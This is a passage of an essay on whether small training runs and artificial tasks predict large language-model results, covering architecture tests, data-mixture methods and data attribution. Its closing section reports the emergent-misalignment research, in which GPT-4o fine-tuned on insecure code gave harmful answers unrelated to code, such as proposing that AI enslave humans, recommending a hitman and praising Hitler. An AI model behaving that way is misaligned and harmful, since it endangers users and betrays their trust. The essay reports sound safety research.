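- A becomes a b or c c.
- B becomes b a or d c.
- C becomes d d or a c.

The string "a b d c" is then an X, because it stands for A B, and so is "d d c c", which stands for C A. The network is given only such strings and has to predict the label. Since "a b" and "c c" both stand for A, they occur equally often with each label. A deep network can use this to treat them as equivalent, then repeat the process one level up.

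*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) gives the conjecture that a deep network needs a number of examples proportional to m^L, while a shallow one needs a number proportional to m^(s^L). With m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, these expressions equal 512 and about 17 million. If the grammar has eight labels, it can produce only about 17 million strings in total, so the shallow network would have to memorize them all.

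The 2023 paper offers its formula as a rule of thumb for estimating, to within an order of magnitude, how many examples real benchmark datasets require. For language, results from the grammars suggested that more data lets a network use longer contexts, and Cagnetta and colleagues based their formula for scaling exponents on this idea. But researchers had tested it on text only at small scale, with single characters and very short contexts, and the grammars did not provide an exponent for English.

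Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented biographies in their series *Physics of Language Models*. A typical one might read: "Tessa Orlan Whitcombe was born on May 4, 1987. She studied at Tufts University and works for Intel." A program picks each attribute at random from a list, so the researchers know exactly how much information the text contains. A university drawn from a list of 300, for example, takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits to specify. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu (2025) used between 50,000 and 2 million biographies to measure how many bits networks of different sizes store after training on each one 100 times. This measurement isn't possible with Wikipedia, because nobody knows how many separate facts it contains.

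In an earlier part of the series, a model often couldn't answer questions about a fact after training on it 100 times in the same words, but could if the wording varied. This probably holds for natural text too. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu (2025) cites Nvidia's comparison of three web collections with equal training budgets. Training on Nemotron-CC, which includes pages that a language model has rewritten, gave an average score of 60.1, compared with 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. The collections also differ in their filters, however, so rewriting may explain only part of the gap.

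### A recall test that misled designers

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Gated convolutions need less because they combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on distance, not content. Researchers used a recall task to check that such designs could still look things up. The network reads pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6", then a single query, "B", and should answer 3. Gated convolutions solved the task perfectly.

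*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) trained 17 language models on the Pile and found that gated convolutions were worse than attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token that would give the same loss.) On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that completed an uncommon pair of tokens already seen in the same passage. An attention model with 70 million weights predicted these tokens better than a convolutional one with 1.4 billion.

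The old task had one query per sequence, always in the same place, and fewer than 50 symbols. Real text requires many lookups at varying distances and has a far larger vocabulary. Arora and colleagues therefore wrote a new version with several queries and 8,192 symbols. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the network has to give the number paired with A, C, F, E and B in turn. Attention solved the task on sequences of up to 512 tokens with 64 numbers to represent each token. Gated convolutions needed about as many numbers per token as there were tokens in the sequence.

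The new task also led to a fix for convolutional models. Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a convolutional model with about 360 million weights, and applied them only at tokens that had occurred before. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the 9.44 of a pure attention model. When they applied attention at random tokens instead, perplexity was 12.94.

### Forecasting perplexity from six small tasks

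Poli, Thomas and colleagues made a broader attempt in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024). Their test suite, MAD, has six tasks that take minutes to train on. Three are forms of recall, and the others are copying a sequence while skipping noise, compressing a sequence into one token, and memorizing a fixed table. They scored 21 designs on these tasks and then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, on the Pile.

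Among successively improved versions of Hyena, a convolutional design, those that scored higher on the artificial tasks also had lower perplexity at every computing budget. Hybrids that mix attention with layers that require less computation also did better on the tasks, and the best new designs had up to 20% lower perplexity than existing ones for the same amount of computation.

The forecasts were noisier across architecture families. Scores on the memorization task barely varied, so they had no predictive value. When Poli and colleagues trained the language models on single bytes instead of word pieces, the standard transformer fell behind Hyena and Mamba, so one set of task scores can't match the rankings for both kinds of input.

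Low perplexity doesn't reliably indicate good performance on other tasks. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), the rank correlation between models' loss on web text and their performance on reasoning tasks was only 0.36. The company Liquid AI, where Poli also worked, had tried searching for architectures by perplexity and found that the results did not transfer reliably to scores on practical tasks. For the models in its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), Liquid AI trained every candidate on natural data and scored it on more than 50 evaluations. It chose a hybrid of short convolutions and a minority of attention layers. MAD had also favored hybrids, but Liquid AI evidently didn't consider artificial tasks reliable enough for choosing one.

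### Testing the predictions at 8 billion weights

Allen-Zhu's architecture studies are probably the largest test of whether such findings hold at scale. Part 4.1 trained networks with up to about 100 million weights on five artificial tasks. In one task, the network gets a shuffled list of links, such as "q→c, a→q, c→m", and has to name the item three steps after a, which is "m", without writing down the steps.

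Transformers could follow two to four times as many steps once Allen-Zhu added Canon layers, which let each token draw directly on the three before it:

h′_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_{t−1} + w₂h_{t−2} + w₃h_{t−3}

Here h_t is one of the numbers that represent token t, and training sets the weights w₀ to w₃ separately for each of those numbers. The layers add less than 0.2% to the size of a transformer.

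The benefit at first disappeared on natural text. In models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic studies, changing only the random starting weights could move benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. Part 4.2 repeated the comparison with 64 larger runs. The table shows the results, including some for linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory.

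| Finding on artificial tasks | Web text, 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | Web text, 1.3 to 8 billion weights, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in all eight matched pairs |
| With Canon layers, a simple linear model matches a more elaborate one | Yes, but within the noise | Yes, to within 0.3 points |
| Linear models are worse at recall | Yes, less convincingly | Yes, clearly |
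| Linear models are slower to learn lookups with several steps | All models fail | No model is reliably better than guessing |

Canon layers also improved results on natural data, but by less than on the artificial tasks. They raised the average over 13 benchmarks by only 0.8 to 1.5 points, though at 8 billion weights they cut the training text needed to reach a given MMLU score by about 28%. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge and common sense, so a large gain in reasoning depth might barely raise the average. Part 4.1 had concluded that the layers' design "never hurts performance", but they lowered the MMLU score of the smallest Mamba2 model, a linear design, from 45.4 to 43.1.

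The recall result carried over well to natural text. Allen-Zhu scattered five people's birth years through 2,000 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text and asked models for one of them. Transformers with 8 billion weights answered correctly more than 97% of the time, while the best linear model of that size was correct 68.2% of the time. Yet linear models matched or beat transformers on the benchmark average.

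The last row is harder to interpret. Allen-Zhu gave the models three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's year. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy, and only the largest transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when unrelated text separated the statements. Allen-Zhu concludes that training on natural text is too insensitive a test for comparing architectures on such skills, and that artificial tasks are the better guide.

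The history of Canon layers supports this, since the earlier null result was misleading. But the argument also makes findings from artificial tasks very hard to refute, because anyone who accepts it can count agreement with results on natural text as support and blame any disagreement on the natural experiment. Perhaps such lookups help so little in predicting ordinary text that the difference between architectures never matters for models trained on it.

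Canon layers may not be essential either. *Mamba-3* (2026) describes a linear model that beat popular alternatives without a separate short convolution. However, it was trained on 100 billion tokens, the amount at which Allen-Zhu found comparisons unreliable.

### Tests that pick the wrong winner

A popular test of long-context recall hides a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for [word] is: 7392041" in a long text. Two of Allen-Zhu's linear models found the number every time in one version with 8,000 tokens, but they often failed to find an ordinary birth year in a text of 2,000 tokens. The strange sentence stands out from the surrounding text, so it is much easier to retain than most facts a reader might ask about.

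*Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) trained 24 architectures on 16 artificial tasks, at about seven minutes a run. One task is to keep a running total and report its last digit, so that 2, 7, 5, 9 gives 2, 9, 4, 3. Transformers and linear models scored near zero on this kind of task, partly because a single mistake in 128 answers counted as failure. Two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, did far better, but they were poor at recall and copying. Language model developers replaced both with transformers years ago. Someone who chose an architecture for text by its scores on running totals would therefore have chosen the wrong one, and the tasks themselves don't indicate how much weight each deserves.

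Effects can also reverse as training continues. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a model first trained on an artificial language of brackets scored 80.8% on an English grammar test after 21 billion tokens of web text, compared with 77.8% for a model trained only on the web text. After 63 billion tokens, the first model scored 75.9% and the second 78.2%.

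### The circularity objection

Arora and colleagues analyzed more than 10 million tokens of the Pile, discovered that recall mattered, and then wrote a recall task that reproduced the difference they had found. When results on such a task agree with results on natural text, they partly confirm an observation already made on natural text. Poli and colleagues drew their tasks from research on how trained transformers work, and included Arora and colleagues' recall task. Allen-Zhu requires tasks to be relevant to real-world skills, and judging that relevance takes some knowledge of the real world. Canon layers also had a precedent in Primer, a transformer with short convolutions inside its attention layers, which an automated search on natural text produced in 2021.

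Experts also disagree about which tasks matter. Allen-Zhu excludes simple recall and copying as too shallow to reveal an architecture's strengths, but simple recall accounted for most of the gap in *Zoology*. Settling this required examining natural text as well as reasoning about the tasks.

The usual reply is that researchers need natural data only to choose and validate a task, and can then compare many designs without any. Allen-Zhu's 64 large runs took about 1.2 million GPU-hours, enough for between 10,000 and 100,000 runs on the artificial tasks. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026), for example, already uses MAD to rank new designs, and cites the 2024 correlation as the reason to trust the ranking.

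This is a good reply, but the old recall task was also chosen once, and designers of gated convolutions kept using it after their models could solve it perfectly, when they could no longer learn from it what the models lacked. MAD's correlation was strongest among variants of a single design, so it is least trustworthy for fundamentally new architectures, which people would most like to test cheaply. Researchers still have to check the tasks against natural text occasionally. With an 8-billion-weight model, one check costs about $100,000, as much as hundreds of runs on artificial tasks, so it is tempting to skip it.

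## Can small training runs find the right data mixture for a large one?

After choosing and filtering their sources, developers have to decide how much of each to use. A language model's data mixture is the share of its training text that comes from each source, such as web pages, code, books and scientific papers. The computing budget limits the total amount of text, so using more code means using less text from other sources.

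The proportions alone can matter a lot. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 billion weights on 150 billion tokens each, mixing the same seven sources in different proportions. The model that used the sources in proportion to their size scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, while the model with the best of the four mixtures scored 37%.

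Nobody can afford to try every mixture at full size. If each of seven sources' shares varies in steps of ten percentage points, there are 8,008 possible mixtures. At Olmo 3's cost of $2.75 million a run, trying them all would take about $22 billion.

The alternative that takes the least compute is a rule that requires no trial runs. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that equal shares and shares proportional to dataset size are still strong baselines. Developers of multilingual models often choose shares in between by raising each language's share of the data to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 3.33, the value used for XLM-R, a language that makes up 1% of a two-language collection gets 20% of the training text. These rules only require counting tokens, but the counts don't show which value of T is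 best.

### Proxy runs and mixing laws

Most other methods use proxy runs, which are small training runs that predict the result of a large one. *DoReMi* (2023) was an early example. A developer trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model while repeatedly raising the share of the sources on which the second model's loss most exceeds the reference model's. Comparing the losses helps distinguish between text that the second model could still learn to predict and unpredictable text, which has a high loss in both models. With the resulting shares, a model 30 times as large trained 2.6 times as fast on the Pile.

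*RegMix* (2024) relies on many independent trials instead. In its main experiment, as Mao and Du (2026) describe it in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, the researchers trained 512 models with a million weights each, every one on a different random mixture of 17 sources from the Pile. They fitted a statistical model to the losses, used it to predict the loss for many untried mixtures, and chose the best one for the large model. The 512 runs took about 2% of the computation needed for the large model, which had a billion weights and trained on 25 billion tokens.

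*REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on a model of that size. The model's average score on 13 tasks was 44.8 with a mixture chosen by people, 47.1 with DoReMi's, 47.4 with RegMix's, and 48.4 with the paper's own method, which changes the mixture during training. Increasing the proxy models from 1 million to 120 million weights changed the result by at most 0.05 points, so very small models seem to be enough when the goal is low loss on web text. None of the 13 tasks tested programming or mathematical calculation.

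A mixing law is an explicit formula for the loss. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, list several, including one by Ye and colleagues in which the loss depends exponentially on the shares. The simpler of Shukor and colleagues' two laws also includes the size of the model and the amount of text:

L = E + 1 / (Σ C_i h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss on the text the developer cares about, h_i is the share of source i in the mixture, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. C_i measures how useful source i is for that text, and γ_i measures how quickly its usefulness grows with its share. The last two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, and E is the part of the loss that remains whatever the mixture and however large the model and dataset. All the constants come from fitting the formula to training runs.

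Suppose the target is code, and the sources are web pages with C = 1 and code with C = 4, both with γ = 0.5. The mixture term is 0.283 with equal shares, 0.250 with code alone, and 0.243 with 94% code and 6% web pages. A little web text helps because, when γ is below 1, the first few percent of a source lower the term more than the last few.

Shukor and colleagues fitted the law to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion weights and used it to predict the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion. The average error ranged from 0.3% on C4 to 4.5% on Wikipedia. The fitting runs took about four times as much computation as one 7-billion-weight run, so they would be worthwhile only for a much larger model. The researchers later found that 10 to 20 mixtures are enough to fit the law, which would reduce the computation needed.

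A developer also can't use the law to decide which loss to minimize. The model that scored 37% on MMLU was trained on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, the collection of instructions and answers. Minimizing the average loss over the seven sources gave a model that scored 32%.

### How often do small runs pick the better dataset?

A prediction error of 1% is too large for choosing between two datasets whose results differ by half a percent. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, including several mixtures, to measure how often small runs lead to the right choice. The models had between 4 million and a billion weights, and the project took about 820,000 H100 hours.

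Ranking the 25 datasets by the scores of models with 150 million weights identified the better dataset for a billion-weight model in about 80% of the 300 pairs, using about 2% of the larger model's computation. Some of the mistakes were probably unavoidable, because changing only the random seed could move a large model's accuracy by a couple of points.

The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes and extrapolating to larger ones. Extrapolation can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at a single size can't. But for the same amount of computation, none of the eight did better than the single-size ranking.

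How Magnusson and colleagues scored the small models made more difference. A small model fails nearly every programming problem, so its accuracy is of little use for comparing datasets. The probability it assigns to a correct solution still varies with the dataset. When they ranked the datasets by this probability, their predictions for two programming tests improved from near chance to about 80% correct. Predictions for two mathematics tests stayed near chance with either score, perhaps because even the billion-weight models solve too few of the problems to give a stable ranking.

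Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, found a different problem with mathematics. They trained 96 models with 1.7 billion weights, each on 50 billion tokens of a different mixture, and checked whether shorter runs ranked the mixtures in the same order. The rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order), averaged over general, programming and mathematics tests, was 0.53 for runs of 2 billion tokens and 0.82 for runs of 12 billion.

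For mathematics alone, the 2-billion-token runs could separate good mixtures from bad ones but did not help find the best. The correlation was 0.85 across all the mixtures but −0.20 among the best quarter.

When the researchers applied RegMix's method to 112 of these short runs, the mixture it chose had an average rank of 38.0 among the 96 models, slightly worse than the 36.7 for equal shares. But the ranks make the chosen mixture look worse than it was. It raised the mathematics score from 9.6% to 14.8%, and its average rank was worse mainly because a drop of 0.3 points on the general tests moved it from 9th place to 52nd.

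Li, Zhao and colleagues had more success with a shortcut that avoids training a model for each mixture. They trained seven models from the same starting point, each with extra text from one source, and averaged their weights in the proportions of the mixture they wanted to test. These merged models ranked mixtures about as well as the 12-billion-token runs, with less than a sixth of the training. The method works only if training doesn't change the weights much, and even the seven models needed about four times as many tokens as the final run.

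### Small sources and repetition

Small runs can also mislead because they repeat data less than a large run does. High-quality sources are often small, so a long training run has to repeat them. Suppose that 10% of a 10-billion-token run comes from a source of 117 million tokens. That is a billion tokens, so the model reads the source about 8.5 times. In a trial with the same proportions but a sixteenth of the length, it reads only 62.5 million tokens from the source, or about half of it.

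Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2023 that up to about four passes through a dataset are nearly as good as new text, and that further passes help less and less. A short trial makes fewer passes through a small source than the full run will, so it makes the source look more valuable than it will be in the full run.

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested a simple correction, shrinking the source in proportion to the run. A source of n tokens that supplies a share h of the T training tokens is repeated Th/n times. Dividing both T and n by 16 leaves this number unchanged. In the example, the trial would use 7.3 million tokens of the source and repeat them 8.5 times.

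They mixed FineWeb, a set of web text large enough not to repeat, with either the 117 million tokens of WikiText or 120 million tokens of abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For each of five model sizes, they varied the share of web text in steps of 0.05 and looked for the share that gave the lowest loss on new text from the smaller source. The full runs used about 3.8 billion tokens.

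For the largest model, the best mixture in the uncorrected trial with a sixteenth of the tokens was 100% WikiText. In the full run, the best share was 15%, or about five repeats, so the trial was off by 0.85. The corrected trial gave 5%, an error of 0.10. The table shows the errors for all five sizes.

| Model size (weights) | WikiText, uncorrected | WikiText, corrected | PubMed, uncorrected | PubMed, corrected |
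|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 345 million | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The correction made the prediction worse for the smallest model. In the full run, that model did best with about 24 repeats of WikiText. Apparently, a sixteenth of WikiText contains too little distinct text to learn from when it is repeated that often.

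The uncorrected method also improves if researchers run trials of several lengths and extrapolate. With two lengths, its error for the largest model on WikiText fell to 0.09, about the same as for a single corrected trial, but it used 19% of the full run's tokens, compared with 6% for the corrected trial. With four lengths, the uncorrected method was more accurate than the corrected one, but it used 94% of the full run's tokens.

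These percentages are per mixture. Trying sixteen mixtures at a sixteenth of the length takes as many tokens as the full run, so even the corrected method adds little to the total training only if a few mixtures are enough or the result can guide several large runs.

The evidence for the correction is weaker with three sources. When Zhou and colleagues combined FineWeb, WikiText and PubMed, a single corrected trial for the 757-million-weight model gave 85% web text, although the best share was 65%. Adding a second length led to the best mixture they had found. Its loss was 2.770, compared with 2.775 for reusing the best WikiText and PubMed shares from the two-source experiments, but changing the random seed can shift the loss by more than this difference. For the 124-million-weight model, the single corrected trial did worse than simple mixtures based on the two-source results, and it took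 four lengths to come close to the best one.

These "best" mixtures all minimize the loss on WikiText or PubMed text, and the best mixture for a benchmark might be different. But the problem probably affects many methods. Zhou and colleagues know of no published method for predicting mixtures that accounts for how often each source repeats, and Shukor and colleagues assume in their law that sources never run out.

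### Abrupt changes in what a model memorizes

Matching the number of repeats doesn't help if the small model is too small to learn what the large one will. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu. A model with 70 million weights memorized almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of its training text, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing when they made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%.

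More training hardly helped. With a share of 20%, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Model size had a similarly abrupt effect. With the mixture held fixed, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then quickly rose above 60%.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and training favors whatever lowers the loss most for the space it takes up. Storing a common fact lowers the loss more than storing a rare one, while each further pattern learned from web text lowers it less than the one before. All the biographies were equally common, so they became worth storing at about the same point.

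This explanation also leads to a formula. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^(−α), the benefit of a little more capacity for web text falls as M^(−(α+1)). A fact is worth storing only if its frequency in the training text exceeds a threshold that falls at the same rate:

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

From the losses of models of different sizes, the researchers estimated an α of 0.283, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. When they measured the threshold directly, the exponent was 1.152. A model ten times as large should therefore be able to learn facts 19 times as rare according to the predicted exponent, or 14 times as rare according to the measured one. This is fairly good agreement for a prediction calculated from the loss on web text alone.

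The theory also suggested that discarding some of the biographies would help, because the rest would then appear more often. The 410-million-weight model learned almost nothing from the full set, but its accuracy rose to 37% when the researchers kept a random half. When they kept 62.5%, its accuracy was nearly zero.

In a small trial, then, a source of facts may look useless even though a larger model would memorize most of it. The effect is probably less dramatic for a source like Wikipedia, whose facts differ in frequency and difficulty and so cross the threshold at different times. Dai and Zheng include a similar competition for capacity in their mixing law. They assume that sources share basic skills but differ in their rare, specialized ones. Although its constants still come from training runs, their law fits the losses better than earlier ones with fewer constants, and they used it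 to find good mixtures for models larger than those used to fit it.

### Why learning rates transfer more easily

Developers also have to choose a learning rate, and theory has replaced most of the large trials for this choice. If they keep the same learning rate as they make a network wider, by adding units to each layer, training eventually becomes unstable, but they can calculate the necessary adjustment in advance.

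Language models usually train with a learning rule called Adam, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. Each unit adds up weighted signals from all n units in the previous layer. In one training step, the changes to these n weights tend to push the sum in the same direction, so they shift it by an amount proportional to nη. To keep the shift the same in a network 16 times as wide, a developer divides the learning rate for those weights by 16, for example from 0.008 at a width of 256 to 0.0005 at a width of 4,096.

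Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out rules of this kind for the different parts of a network, including its starting weights. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. That model scored higher than the published results for the original GPT-3 of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much computation as the training.

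The adjustment depends on how many signals each unit adds up, which the designer knows, and hardly at all on what the text is about. The starting value of 0.008 depends on the data, so it has to come from a small run. The rule for width doesn't cover longer training. Zhou and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell as runs got longer, though it was largely the same for different mixtures.

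No comparable rule exists for the mixture, because the best share for each source depends on what the sources contain, how large they are, how much they overlap and how much the model can store.

### What still has to be run

Some methods come close to choosing a mixture from measurements of the data. *CHAMELEON* (Xie, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) briefly trains one small model on equal shares of every source, averages the model's internal representations of samples from each source, and gives more weight to sources that resemble the others. Finding the shares took 0.8 GPU-hours, compared with 7.4 for DoReMi and 56 for training the final model with 684 million weights. The resulting mixture gave a lower loss than equal shares or DoReMi's mixture. However, the preference for typical sources is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't predict how much any mixture will lower the loss.

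The value of a source depends on the others in the mixture, which is the main obstacle to a simple calculation. Mao and Du analyzed RegMix's runs and found that several sources that looked weak on their own were useful in combination, especially with web text. With 17 sources, there are 136 possible pairs. In a simulation, they could recover the ranking with about 25% fewer runs by choosing the trial mixtures systematically instead of at random.

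Before training anything, a developer can count the tokens in each source, work out how often a planned run would repeat them, and design small trials that repeat them equally often. The developer can also use theory to adjust the learning rate for a wider model, but still needs trial runs to find the best share for each source. Tiny models may be enough if the goal is a low loss on web text, but for mathematics and code the trials have to be longer or the models larger. If the mixture includes a source of rare facts, the developer may not learn whether the large model will memorize them until after training it.

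## Can the effect of particular training data be predicted without training again?

Mixing laws deal with whole sources, such as all the code or all of Wikipedia. Developers may also want to know which documents a model learned a false claim from, or what would change if they deleted one author's books. They could answer each question with an ablation, but for a large model every ablation takes as much compute as the original training run. Data attribution estimates how particular training examples affected a model's behavior, ideally without training again.

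### Influence functions

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974. Ideally, training ends at a point where the examples' pulls on the weights cancel out. If one example disappears, so does its pull, and the weights shift until the remaining pulls balance again. The influence function estimates how much this shift changes the loss on a test example:

change in test loss ≈ g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

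Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on the removed example, which gives the direction and strength of its pull on the weights. H is the curvature, a table of how quickly the slopes of the total training loss change as the weights move. Multiplying g_i by the inverse of H gives how far the weights shift, which is less in directions where the loss curves more sharply. The gradient of the test loss, g_test, converts that shift into a change in test loss.

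In the simplest case, the "network" is a single number θ, fitted to ten measurements whose average is 5. The loss on a measurement x is (θ − x)²/2. If one measurement is 14, the gradient of its loss is 5 − 14 = −9. The total loss has curvature 10, so removing that measurement should lower θ by about 9/10 = 0.9. It actually lowers θ by 1, to 4, the average of the other nine. With 1,000 measurements, the estimate would be off by 0.1%.

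The formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. Neither is generally true of neural networks. The formula also uses the curvature of the loss, which for a network with ten million weights is a table with 10¹⁴ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

### A linear rule from 300,000 networks

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used brute force instead. They trained a network on a random half of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, recorded its output on a test photograph, and repeated this with many other random halves. The output they recorded was the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a linear rule to the results:

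margin ≈ θ₀ + Σ θ_i, over the training photographs i in the half

The rule adds a fixed amount to the margin for each photograph, whatever else is in the training set. Its predictions for new random halves of the data had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on those halves.

Fitting these rules took 300,000 trained networks, and the whole project, which also covered other subset sizes and a set of satellite images, took about four million. This was possible because each CIFAR-10 network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor. Eight processors could train 40,000 a day, or all 300,000 in about a week. At Olmo 3's price per run, 300,000 runs would cost $825 billion.

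The rules also worked for subsets that were far from random. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training photographs, or 0.4% of the total, made networks give the wrong answer. Mislabeling 35 of them had the same effect. So the influence of a training example can be close to additive, even though training consists of many nonlinear steps. This makes the effect of data simpler than the last premise of the argument against deduction might suggest, but Ilyas and colleagues discovered it by training networks, which they also needed to find every θ_i.

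### Replaying a training run backward

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, returned to influence functions but did without the curvature formula. They give every training example a weight w_i, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if someone removes the example. The loss on a test example then depends on all these weights, and for small changes it is roughly linear:

f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (w_i − 1) × ∂f/∂w_i

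To get the slopes ∂f/∂w_i, their program goes backward through the recorded training run one step at a time. It starts with the effect of the final network weights on the test loss and adds up each example's contributions from the steps that used it. The slopes are exact for that run, and one backward pass is enough to predict the effect of removing any set of examples.

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such predictions with the linear datamodeling score:

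1. Remove a random 1% of the training data, and repeat this to get many different subsets.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on a test example.
3. Predict the same losses with the attribution method.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, and average it over many test examples.

MAGIC scored 0.96 out of 1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. It scored 0.97 on fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a Google language model, where the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

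Part of the improvement comes from Ilyas and Engstrom keeping the starting weights and the order of the examples the same in every run, so that only the data can change the result. They also remove examples at random, and the score falls as they remove more because the linear approximation gets worse. Deleting every document on one subject would probably cause a larger and less linear change than random removal does.

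The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each test example needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to spread a limited number of passes over many test examples. With a separate pass for each of 500 test examples, MAGIC scored 0.91 for an image network and 0.995 for fine-tuning a small language model on 2,048 passages from TinyStories. With 50 passes for all 500, their best method scored 0.34 and 0.39. With 100, it scored 0.45 and 0.55. These scores are better than the alternatives they tried achieved, but far below the scores with separate passes.

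### Do attributions from small models hold for large ones?

Developers could save more computation by calculating attributions on a small model and applying them to a large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, using image networks and TRAK, one of the earlier approximate methods. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, TRAK's attributions predicted the largest network's losses with a score of 0.21 when computed on that network itself, and 0.19 when computed on a network 1,000 times smaller.

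A score of 0.21 is poor, so this mostly shows that rough estimates are no worse when they are made with a small network instead of a large one. More accurate attributions might depend on details that differ between small and large networks, and Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could behave differently.

They also trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets. The choice of dataset affected the losses of models with 57 million and 760 million weights in similar ways, even on tests where the small models did no better than guessing. With 40 million weights, the similarity broke down on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

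### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

Attribution methods predict a quantity chosen in advance, such as the loss on a particular photograph. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect that few people would have thought to measure. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that result and adds new experiments.

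Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For example, it proposed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

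This effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. A programmer who read the original dataset carefully would have found the flaws and predicted that the model would write flawed code. Counting the flaws would not have distinguished the original dataset from the harmless one in which the user asked for insecure code, because the two differed only in the user's request.

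Before publication, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who supervised the work, calls this a "little survey" and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* also says that, as far as the team knows, nobody had predicted it.

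Ratings of surprise record people's expectations less precisely than probabilities would have, but much better than recollection does. The blog post *On Emergent Misalignment* describes people on Twitter who said they had expected the result all along. Evans answered one of them by citing the survey.

The size of the effect is open to dispute. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a forum post by another team, objects that the most striking rates depend on hand-picked questions, or on asking for answers formatted like code, which makes the test resemble the training data. Betley and colleagues also found that such formatting raises the rate. The objection weakens the 20% figure as an estimate of the model's behavior in ordinary use, but doesn't explain why the original model gave no harmful answers to the same questions.

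A small training run would probably have missed the effect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini barely showed it after the same training, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about half the time. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand why it is wrong to give insecure code to an unsuspecting user. Other datasets, such as one of bad medical advice, have since produced broad misbehavior in models with as few as 500 million weights, so the smallest model that shows the effect depends on the data.

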